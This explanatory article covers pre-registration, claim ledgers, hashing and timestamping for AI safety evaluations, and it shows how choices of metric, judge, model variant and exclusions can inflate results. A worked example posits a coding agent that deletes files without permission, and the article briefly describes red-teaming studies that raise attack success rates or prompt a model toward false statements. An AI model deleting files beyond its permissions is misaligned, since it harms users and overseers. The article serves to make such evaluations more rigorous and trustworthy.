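# Pre-registration and Public Claim Ledgers for AI Safety Evaluations

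## Why it matters who wrote a safety test, and when

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or would help someone who wants to do harm. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run these tests before releasing a new model. They publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. Often these are internally run evaluations, meaning the company designed, ran and scored the test itself. Pre-registration and public claim ledgers make such results easier for outsiders to check. Pre-registration means recording the plan of a test, including the pass mark, before anyone knows the results. A claim ledger is a numbered public list of the developer's claims, with the evidence for each claim and its limits.

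*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how a red-team evaluation usually works. Testers write adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to draw out bad behaviour. They collect the model's responses, score them for harmfulness and compare the result with earlier models or a threshold. The company then presents the result as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Kaur points out that the score depends not only on the model but also on how the testers prompted it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

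### From a score to a safety claim

A safety claim is a published statement that a system is safe enough, below a risk threshold or adequately safeguarded. Such a claim, for example "The model is safe enough to release," is normative because it includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, "The model refused 94% of these prompts" is a descriptive result from one test.

The same sentence may or may not be a normative claim, depending on how a paper uses it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of a safeguard. One example is a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench,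 a public set of harmful requests. To evaluate it, a reader would need the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the exact model version. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold.

It is easy to miss the inference between a test result and a judgment about safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that future patients would also do better is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which may also have to consider side effects and cost. Similarly, if an AI system responds safely to 94% of test prompts,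 evaluators might infer that it will do so for a similar share of real users' requests, and then judge it safe enough. The inference fails if real attackers write harder prompts than the testers did, and the evaluation fails if the remaining 6% includes something catastrophic.

Even a perfect score may be weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000, or on 1 in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one. Someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to about 44%, which is hardly a basis for a release decision. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result is strong evidence for the better hypothesis. So a descriptive result can support a normative claim, but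 how strongly depends on facts that the score leaves out.

### What a tester can change after seeing the results

A test involves many decisions, most of which could reasonably be made in more than one way. This becomes a problem when the tester makes them after seeing the results.

| Choice | A version that flatters the system |
|---|---|
| Metric | Count one attempt per prompt instead of fifty |
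| Threshold | Set the pass mark just beyond the score the model got |
| Model version | Report the best of several variants |
| Prompts | Drop a category in which the model did badly |
| Grader | Keep the judge that finds the least harm |
| Exclusions | Discard awkward responses as errors |
| Stopping point | End the test while the tally looks good |
| Publication | Leave the whole test out of the system card |

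The metric alone can turn a low failure rate into a high one, so a developer who wants a low number and an attacker who wants a high one could both report honestly. If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods. One method had 392 tries at each prompt and a reported success rate of 89%, while the other had one try and a reported rate of 31%. In their own experiment, they sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with a different judge and a single try, had reported 31% for the same prompts and model.

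Those 160 prompts also show how much the test set matters. Ten of them concerned political activities that OpenAI's usage policy supposedly forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. This loose selection made models look worse than they were, and a selection of easy prompts would make them look better than they are.

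Researchers have measured the effect of the grader better than that of any other choice a test's author makes. Many safety tests use a second language model, the judge, to label each response harmful or harmless. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. One judge model then labeled them under twelve differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With a pass mark of 20%, the model would have passed under three wordings and failed under nine. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 percentage points, and the models at the top and bottom of the safety ranking kept their places under all twelve wordings. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment can't show which wording gives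 the most accurate labels.

Changing the judge model can matter even more. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. Leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges, although their accuracy rarely changed much. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model labelled texts by their stance on abortion. The share it labelled as opposed ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, while the reference labels gave 67.5%. Neither study was a safety test, but safety tests use the same kind of judge.

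The clearest case involving model versions comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models' capability by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some providers publish only their best score. Nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Safety results have a similar problem. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), seven of nine providers publish quantitative safety metrics, but no public mechanism ties those metrics to the model in service. For example, the model name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of different systems over nineteen months.

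A developer's choice of whether to publish a test at all is the hardest one for outsiders to see. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little on why the developer had picked the reported tests, or whether it had run others and left them out. Developers also choose when to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 87% of developer-run evaluations appeared at the model's release. The later ones tended to be fuller, though the sample was small, and by then people had been using the models for months or years.

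### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Suppose a developer tests a new safeguard that does nothing. By the usual convention in statistics, a single analysis has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, which is called a false positive. If the developer runs ten independent analyses, the chance that none of them shows an improvement is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Readers can discount a false positive if they see all ten analyses, but if they see only that one, they will take the error rate to be 5%.

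In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated thousands of datasets that contained no effect. Picking the best of ten unrelated outcome measures gave false positives about 40% of the time, and larger samples did not lower that rate. Trying twelve methods of excluding outliers on a single outcome gave false positives almost 30% of the time. A researcher who checks the result after every new observation, and stops only when it is "significant", is certain to get a false positive eventually, given unlimited time and money.

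Researchers can bias their results without acting in bad faith. Stefan and Schönbrodt stress that there is usually more than one right way to analyse a dataset, and that people find good arguments afterwards for the way that gave the answer they hoped for. This happens outside companies too. In one survey they cite, more than 60% of researchers admitted to reporting outcomes selectively, so hiring an independent tester would leave part of the problem in place. But Carro and colleagues note that commercial developers have a strong incentive to show their systems in a good light. Developers also tend to document less than outside testers. For 180 model-test pairs that both groups had reported, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that developers filled in 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields and outsiders filled in 16.6%.

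The 40% figure is at the upper end for ten tries because it assumes that the analyses are unrelated. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so trying many of them carries less risk of a false positive than trying as many unrelated ones. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. By the formula above, the risk of a false positive is 23% for 5 independent tries, 62% for 19 and 75% for 27. An outsider doesn't know how many variants were tried or how alike they were, and so cannot pick the right correction. Even without any selection, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard that Yang and Chen audited were too small to count as statistical evidence.

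### Four devices and the doubts they address

Pre-registration deals with timing by having the developer record a dated plan before running a test. The plan sets out the hypotheses, methods, analysis and a decision rule for which results will count as pass, fail or undecided. The developer may depart from the plan, but must disclose each deviation with its reason and timing. In the safeguard example, a reader could then see that the plan listed ten analyses and that nine found nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state what would falsify their conclusions and whether they pre-registered those conditions. PREP-Eval, the protocol of Carro and colleagues, covers AI evaluations in general. For research that uses language models to label data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking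 by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by having researchers register their prompts and settings, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot tune them to that model. The benefit depends on how detailed the plan is and whether someone compares it with the report. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes vague plans as a continuing problem and leaves the comparison to the reader. Pre-registration also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing an easy test.

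A claim ledger is meant to keep a result such as "refused 94% of these prompts" from being broadened to "safe". Each entry has a number, the exact claim, the evidence, the limits and a current status, so that a claim about one model version is not mistaken for a claim about its successor. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a system for AI-assisted research, keeps such a ledger mainly to prevent this inflation. For example, it distinguishes the claim that a procedure records fingerprints of its files from the claim that recording them makes research more reproducible, which needs its own evidence. A ledger requires claims precise enough to write down, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there are enough of them. On the risk of humans losing control of AI, Cotra finds companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and thinks producing more evidence currently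 matters more than verifying what companies already claim.

If a developer releases the scoring code and the test records, anyone can recompute the reported number and see which responses the code excluded and how it counted repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on attack success often define the rate ambiguously and omit its computation from the code they release. Recomputing the number can expose mistakes and hidden choices in the calculation, but it can't show whether the prompts were any good.

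Outside attack, or external adversarial testing, addresses coverage. People independent of the developer try to make the system fail, and they can use methods the developer never thought of. One reproduced failure shows that the system can fail in that way, whereas by Kaur's reasoning a clean result on a fixed set of prompts, however long, is almost no evidence of whether a rare failure is possible. Such testing already happens, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods.

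Neither "claim ledger" nor "evaluation packet" has a standard definition yet. An evaluation packet is the bundle of test cases, prompts, grading rules and records behind one safety result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) uses "claim ledger" for a file that traces every number in a research programme to a row and keeps superseded claims next to their replacements. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a "claim inventory" for conference papers. Other authors publish claim-evidence tables, such as the "evidence index" in *CANONIC* (2026), which matches each claim to a command readers can run. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) uses "evidence ledger" and "evidence packet" in a workflow that checks written claims against sources and involves no safety test.

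## What a pre-registration of a safety evaluation fixes

PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, is a step-by-step protocol for planning, pre-registering and reporting an AI evaluation. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects. PREP-Eval has six phases, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third, before they collect any data.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

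In phase 1, the evaluators set their goals and write down why they are running the test, who will use the result and which system they are testing. They separate the project's purpose, such as informing a release decision, from its technical objective, which is to estimate a specific quantity to a specific precision. They also list their budget, deadlines and risks, and any expectations about the outcome that might bias the design.

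In phase 2, the design phase, the evaluators survey the existing methods, choose one, give a reason for the choice other than its popularity, and specify how they will analyse the data. In phase 3 they write this up as a project plan, and at step 3.2 they submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They may leave out sensitive details, and may show the plan only to a regulator or another trusted party. Carro and colleagues see an extra benefit in public registration because reviewers can ask for changes, which a developer that had already run the test in secret could not make without running it again.

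In phase 4, the evaluators set up and run the test, recording the system's version, its settings and any errors. In phase 5, they explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and work out how uncertain the result is. In phase 6, they draw conclusions and review what went wrong. In the last step, 6.4, they complete the registration by filing a final report next to the original plan and explaining every deviation.

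At step 5.1, PREP-Eval lets evaluators revise the analysis and define which cases to exclude after looking at the data, as long as they document the changes. This makes sense in exploratory research but is too loose for a safety claim, because a developer who has seen the failures can write an exclusion rule that removes them. A safety plan should therefore fix its exclusions at step 3.2. Carro and colleagues also leave out how to turn a result into a deployment decision, because the acceptable error depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be fine for an image classifier but catastrophic for a self-driving car.

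### A red-teaming study in the PREP-Eval template

Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical one. In one of the existing studies, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. They collected 20,000 statements and had people label each as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They trained a classifier on these labels, then used it to reward another model for writing prompts that led to false statements. The completions were false for 74% of 100 such prompts, compared with 30% of 100 ordinary prompts.

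Most of the template was easy to fill in from the published paper. The goal was a varied set of prompts that raised the share of false completions from about 30% to above 70%. But several entries stayed empty or needed a guess:

- The researchers had not publicly registered a plan.
- They had no measure of how varied the prompts were, although variety was part of the goal.
- They gave no margin of error for the 74%.
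- They did not break the results down by topic.
- Carro and colleagues had to estimate the six-month timeline.

The missing margin of error affects the verdict. If the 100 prompts were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could be above or below the 70% target. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the prompts were mostly about a few political subjects and so were less varied than the researchers had hoped. A registered decision rule would have settled whether Casper and colleagues would have counted 65% as a failure, but the template can't show this because Carro and colleagues filled it in afterwards.

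### The fields of a safety plan

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a more specific template. It is for behavioural experiments on AI systems in general, but most of its fields suit safety tests. To show why a plan needs so many fields, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Their anchoring scores ranged from below zero, the reverse of anchoring, to above 1.0, while people typically score 0.3 to 0.6.

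A plan for a safety evaluation first has to identify the system being tested. Vaccaro asks for the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and for the date of access if the model runs on a company's servers. The plan should also fix the safeguards, meaning the system prompt, filters and permissions around the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. The problems they describe include models that update and safety filters that change in the middle of a study. One remedy is to keep a fixed snapshot of the system for the whole study.

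The plan should also cover elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the behaviour. It should specify how many attempts they get at each task, how many steps or words the model may use, which tools it has and whether testers may retrain it. Vaccaro notes that a larger budget can change a model's strategy as well as its score. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts elicitation experiments in the same step as designing the test protocol.

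The plan should include the test cases word for word, or the list they come from and the method for sampling it. It also needs the grader's exact version and instructions, and a procedure for cases where graders disagree. Ordinary scoring code matters as much as a judge model does. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, the model's measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, removed traces of that software from the answers before scoring, so that the scoring was blind to the setup.

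A pre-registration fixes which results count by setting the sample size, the exclusions and the stopping rule, which specifies when testing ends. Models sometimes refuse a task, crash or return something unreadable, and testers can drop such cases, retry them or count them as failures. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* gives the example of rerunning an invalid case once with identical settings, then dropping it if it is still invalid. Its template also sets a limit on invalid answers, above which researchers discard the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses an intention-to-treat analysis, a method from medical trials that keeps every case in its originally assigned group.

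The last item is the decision rule, which should have one main outcome and three possible verdicts. The system passes if the whole range of plausible failure rates lies below the threshold, and fails if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes the threshold, the verdict is undecided, and the developer may not make the claim. Without an undecided verdict, a developer could treat "not shown to be unsafe" as "safe". The plan should also include the next step after an undecided result, such as a larger test on new cases.

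### Pilots and amendments

Developers need pilot tests to find out whether the tasks work and the grader can read the answers. Pilots become a problem when a developer uses them to find the version with the fewest failures and registers only that one. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but readers should know about the other fourteen. Researchers can still lie about this, but Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their raw outputs.

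Keeping pilot cases out of the final test also helps. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, used earlier cases only for diagnosis. It fixed the new dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run, limited how often the system could be modified, and kept all failed attempts. Once the researchers had seen the formal dataset, they could not tune the system on it and then present the same data as independent evidence.

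*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* shows how badly pilot results can mislead. The researchers tried eleven combinations of prompts and settings on tasks where they knew there was no effect. They registered the combinations on March 25, 2026, and, following their protocol, reran them on the next eligible model. Seven had produced a false effect on the previous model, but only one of those seven did so on the new one.

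PREP-Eval places pilots at step 4.1, after registration, so any change made because of a pilot counts as a deviation. Vaccaro also allows researchers to register in stages, with rules for using the pilot results. For example, they might commit to harder tasks if the model gets more than 90% right. For a safety test, a developer could commit to stronger prompts if the pilot produces no failures.

Plans often have to change, and it matters most what the researchers had seen by then. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) documents such changes clearly. The researchers registered forecasts about GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made their simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, still without having seen the outcomes they were predicting. After seeing the outcomes, they found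 an error in some of the registered estimates, corrected it, and labelled the corrected version "not outcome-blind".

These three dates deserve different degrees of trust. The March forecasts preceded the release, while the April ones preceded only the researchers' access to the outcomes. The correction came after both, so readers have to judge whether it was made in good faith. An amendment to a safety plan should therefore state its date, its reason and which results its authors already knew. An independent timestamp can confirm the date. Singh adds the useful habit of reporting in which direction each late decision moved the main result.

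### Claims of absence

A developer testing for dangerous behaviour usually hopes to find nothing, and a small or careless test makes that easier, whereas it would hinder most researchers, who hope to find an effect. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, deletes files without permission in 1% of tasks. A test of 50 tasks then has about a 60% chance of finding no such deletion (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60).

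The pre-registered plan has to fix the test's statistical power, which is the chance that the test detects a problem of a given size. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, argues that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It recommends choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and making the study large enough to have at least 95% power to detect it.

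A related claim is that a change, such as a new feature or a cheaper version of the model, has made no difference to safety. Failing to find a difference does not establish this, because a very small test can miss a real one. The developer has to declare a margin in advance and then show that the difference is smaller than that margin, usually with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to reduce running costs) performed as well as the original, and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance.

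Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here m is the margin, and d is the share of items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the claim, and the 0.842 to 80% power in one direction. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. But they differed on 17.66% of the items, so the formula gives 2,730 items for a margin of 2 points.

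If two versions do not truly differ, a test with 2,730 items has an 80% chance of showing that one is at most 2 points worse than the other. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence in both directions, where the power is closer to 60%. Safety claims usually concern only one direction, but they need more than 80% power. Reaching 95% would take about 4,780 items, and halving the margin would quadruple either number.

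A larger sample doesn't help if the test is too easy to pass. If the tasks give an agent no reason to delete files, it will delete few, however many tasks it does. One safeguard is a positive control, in which testers run the same tasks on an agent altered to delete files. If the test misses those deletions, a clean result for the real agent is weak evidence that it deletes few files. The developer also has to decide whose effort the test should represent. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that studies often measure how well people use an AI system now, while the safety question is how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

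### A worked example

Suppose that a developer wants to claim that its coding agent deletes files without permission in under 1% of tasks. The example is invented, but the calculations are standard. The registered plan might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When tidying up a software project, the agent deletes files without permission in under 1% of tasks |
| System | One dated model version, with its system prompt, tools and permission filter |
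| Elicitation | Up to 200 steps and one attempt per task, with the wording that caused the most deletions in the pilot |
| Test cases | 299 tasks, each from a different project, drawn at random from a fixed list |
| Grader | A script compares the files before and after, and two people check whether the user gave permission |
| Exclusions | After a crash, rerun once, then take the next task on a reserve list; any unauthorised deletion before the crash counts as a failure |
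| Stopping rule | Run all 299 tasks, whatever happens |
| Decision rule | Pass with no failures, undecided with 1 to 6, fail with 7 or more |

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true share of tasks in which the agent deletes files without permission. The chance that it does not do so in a single task is 1 − p, so the chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

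(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 299 this gives p = 0.997%, just under the threshold. For 298 tasks the bound is 1.0002%, so 299 tasks is the smallest test that can support the claim. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe.

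Now suppose that the agent deletes files without permission in one of the 299 tasks. The observed rate is 0.33%, which is still well under 1%. But the upper bound now has to allow for either no failures or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With n = 299, the solution is about 1.58%. The verdict is undecided, so the developer may not make the claim, but the test has not shown that the claim is false. Showing that would require at least seven failures, because an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has an 8% chance of six or more failures and only a 3% chance of seven or more.

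A test that allows one failure needs 473 tasks. If the developer sees one failure in the first 299 tasks, runs another 174, and claims a pass if those are clean, an unsafe agent gets two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing all of the first 299 tasks, plus a 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing all 174 extra tasks. The total is 7.6%, above the promised 5%.

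A developer who wants a second chance can plan for it. For example, the agent could pass with no failures in 368 tasks, or with one failure there and none in a further 187. This keeps the total chance of a wrong pass below 5%. A simpler option is to run a larger test from the start and allow a failure or two:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
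|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

All three tests limit the chance of a wrong pass to 5%, but a good agent is more likely to pass the larger ones. An agent that deletes files in only 1 task in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of failing the smallest test. So under this rule, a developer that is confident in its system has a reason to run more tasks.

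Small flaws in the data can also change the verdict. If 12 of the 299 tasks crash and the developer drops them, a clean result in the other 287 gives an upper bound of 1.04%, and the agent no longer passes. If the grader notices only 80% of unauthorised deletions, the bound for 299 clean tasks rises from 1.00% to 1.25%, and the test needs 373 tasks. The positive control estimates that percentage before the real test.

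The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. Suppose the developer instead writes 23 tasks for each of 13 projects, again making 299. Tasks in the same project share files, instructions and conventions, so the agent is likely to behave similarly in all of them. If it always behaved the same way throughout a project, the test would contain only 13 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 21%.

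The effective sample size is usually in between. Statisticians often approximate it by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of tasks per project and r is the correlation between them. With k = 23 and a modest r of 0.1, the 299 tasks count as about 93 independent ones, and the bound is about 3.2%. Reaching the original bound would take roughly 960 tasks of this kind. The hypothetical comparison of face recognition systems by Carro and colleagues may have the same weakness. Its plan requires errors below 1% in every demographic group, but each group has only ten faces, and many images of the same ten people are not independent tests.

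The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every task has the same outcome. The developer therefore has to assume a value in the plan, or avoid the problem by taking one task from each of 299 projects.

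## How a reader can verify that the plan came first

The plan for the 299 file-deletion tasks restrains the developer only if the developer wrote it before running them. The date at the top of a document is poor evidence of that, because anyone can type a date. Publishing the whole plan in advance would settle the matter, but it would also reveal the test cases, which could end up in a model's training data or, for some dangerous capabilities, help people do harm. A developer can instead commit to a plan now and reveal it later:

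1. The developer writes the plan as a file in a fixed format.
2. A program computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes.
3. The developer sends the hash, but not the plan, to an independent service that records it with the time.
4. The developer runs the test.
5. The developer publishes the plan with the results.
6. A reader computes the hash of the published plan and compares it with the recorded one.

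If the two hashes match, the published plan is the file that existed when the service recorded its hash.

### Hashes and salts

SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, written as 64 letters and digits. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. In an example on PyPI, a download site for Python software, changing a pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80 changes the hash from one starting 9cb2a71b to one starting 77559d46. Reordering the lines would also change the hash, so the plan needs a fixed format.

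A hash proves that a document has not changed since someone hashed it, but not when that person did so (*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 2026). The date has to come from the service in step 3.

A hash hides a plan only if the plan is hard to guess. A competitor who knows the wording of a plan except for the pass mark, a percentage with one decimal place, can hash all 1,001 possible versions in well under a second and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the developer adds a random string, called a salt, to the plan before hashing it and reveals the salt along with the plan. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a protocol for judging forecasts about science, uses 16-byte salts. The competitor would then have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for each version of the plan.

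For two of its lists, the same protocol hashes each line separately with its own salt, so the forecaster can reveal one prediction and keep the others secret. A developer could use this method to reveal its pass mark and grading rules while withholding dangerous prompts.

### Where the date comes from

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for timestamps. A timestamping authority receives a hash of the plan, adds the time, signs both with its private key and sends back the result. Anyone can check the signature offline using the authority's public key. The authority never sees the plan, but readers have to trust it not to backdate anything and to keep its key safe. The timestamp covers only one version of one file. The IETF draft *Proof of Process* (2026) points out that such a timestamp doesn't show how the document evolved.

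A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove them. The open-source project Sigstore runs one called Rekor, mainly for software signatures. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, the root, which the operator signs. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The PyPI page includes a receipt for entry number 76,716,892, whose path needs about 27 hashes. If the operator altered an old entry, the new root would be inconsistent with the earlier signed roots, and anyone who had kept one of those could prove the change.

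OpenTimestamps, which dates from 2016 according to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), needs no trusted authority. Its servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in the same way and put the root into the Bitcoin blockchain. Backdating an entry would mean rewriting old blocks, which would take an enormous amount of computing power. The drawback is that users have to wait for a block. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps for seven steps of its research. For four steps the block came before the first results. For the other three it came 5 to 22 minutes after, so readers have to rely on the authors' own logs for the order of those steps. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) had a similar problem in one of its studies, because the researchers made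 the proofs after the run had started. Researchers can avoid this by waiting for the block before they start.

Researchers can file a plan, or just its hash, with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free repository run by a non-profit organisation. OSF freezes and dates a copy, which they can keep private for up to four years. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) filed hashes at four milestones between 13 and 16 October 2026 and made the registrations public when the paper appeared. The evidence for the timing of its later follow-up work is in private records.

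OSF can also help when the test questions have to stay secret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered its plan on OSF in May but kept the full question set private so that future models would not train on it. The paper gives the hash of the frozen archive, which reviewers can use to check that their copy matches the original. It also discloses that its two main analysis scripts changed five times after the freeze.

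Many researchers rely on the history of a code repository, which can involve two different times. When a researcher commits (saves) a change, the time comes from their own computer and can be set to anything. When they push the change to a host such as GitHub, the time comes from the host. *Inside the Trap* (2026) reports both times for its registrations. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the researchers marked their protocol as final on 13 October, but it first reached GitHub at 12:25 on 14 October, and the models' outputs followed at 13:53. Outsiders can be sure only of the 14 October date for the protocol.

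All these services show that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it didn't exist earlier, so the outputs pushed at 13:53 could in principle have been a week old. To prove that results came after a plan, researchers have to make the results depend on something nobody could have known before the plan was fixed.

### PRML, a format for sealing a pass mark

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, packages the six steps for tests of machine learning models. Nearly everything known about this small project comes from its developer, C. Öztürk. As of late August 2026, it had received no outside funding. As of November, it still had a single maintainer and no independent implementation.

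Öztürk, posting as sk8ordie84, in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, describes trying to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on a coding test and getting 54%. The published documents did not settle which version of the test the team had used, or whether 67% was the best of several runs. PRML therefore requires nine fields, written before the run:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
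| version | Edition of the format | prml/0.1 |
| claim_id | Unique identifier of the claim | A long number |
| created_at | Date and time, as given by the developer | 1 May 2026, 12:00 |
| metric | What the test measures | accuracy |
| comparator | How to compare the score with the pass mark | >= |
| threshold | The pass mark | 0.85 |
| dataset | Name and hash of the test set | imagenet-val-2012 |
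| seed | Starting value for the random number generator | 42 |
| producer | Who makes the claim | studio-11.co |

A program called falsify puts these fields into a standard form and hashes them. It can also obtain an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Rekor entry. After the test, the developer enters the score and the program returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. With a pass mark of 0.85, a score of 0.934 passes and a score of 0.80 fails. If someone has lowered the pass mark to 0.80 since the fields were hashed, the program returns TAMPERED, even for a score of 0.934, which is above both marks.

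The program can return TAMPERED only if it has a copy of the original hash that the developer has not replaced. PyPI's *PRML pre-registration integration for Giskard scenario results*, which documents an add-on for another testing tool, warns that without a separately stored hash, the program takes the hash from the file itself. It can then return only PASS or FAIL, and it does not detect a changed pass mark.

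In a funding request on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, Öztürk writes that PRML does not prove a result correct: "It proves the bar was locked first." This slightly overstates what PRML proves. A PRML receipt establishes that the file existed no later than the timestamp, and it carries a warning that it does not show that the run happened afterwards. The score is also just a number that the developer types in.

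Öztürk calls the missing link between plan and run the main remaining technical gap, and budgeted $13,000 of a $30,000 work plan to close it. Another $5,000 was for an independent security review. The November version of falsify includes a "linkage" command, but according to its PyPI page, a receipt still does not show whether the timestamp came before the run.

The nine fields also leave out much of what a safety plan needs. PRML makes naming the model optional and has no required fields for elicitation, the grader's instructions, exclusions or the stopping rule. Its single pass mark cannot record an undecided verdict. In the file-deletion test, a PRML pass mark of zero failures would produce a FAIL for one to six failures, which count as undecided under the registered rule. A developer using PRML for such a test would also have to hash a fuller plan.

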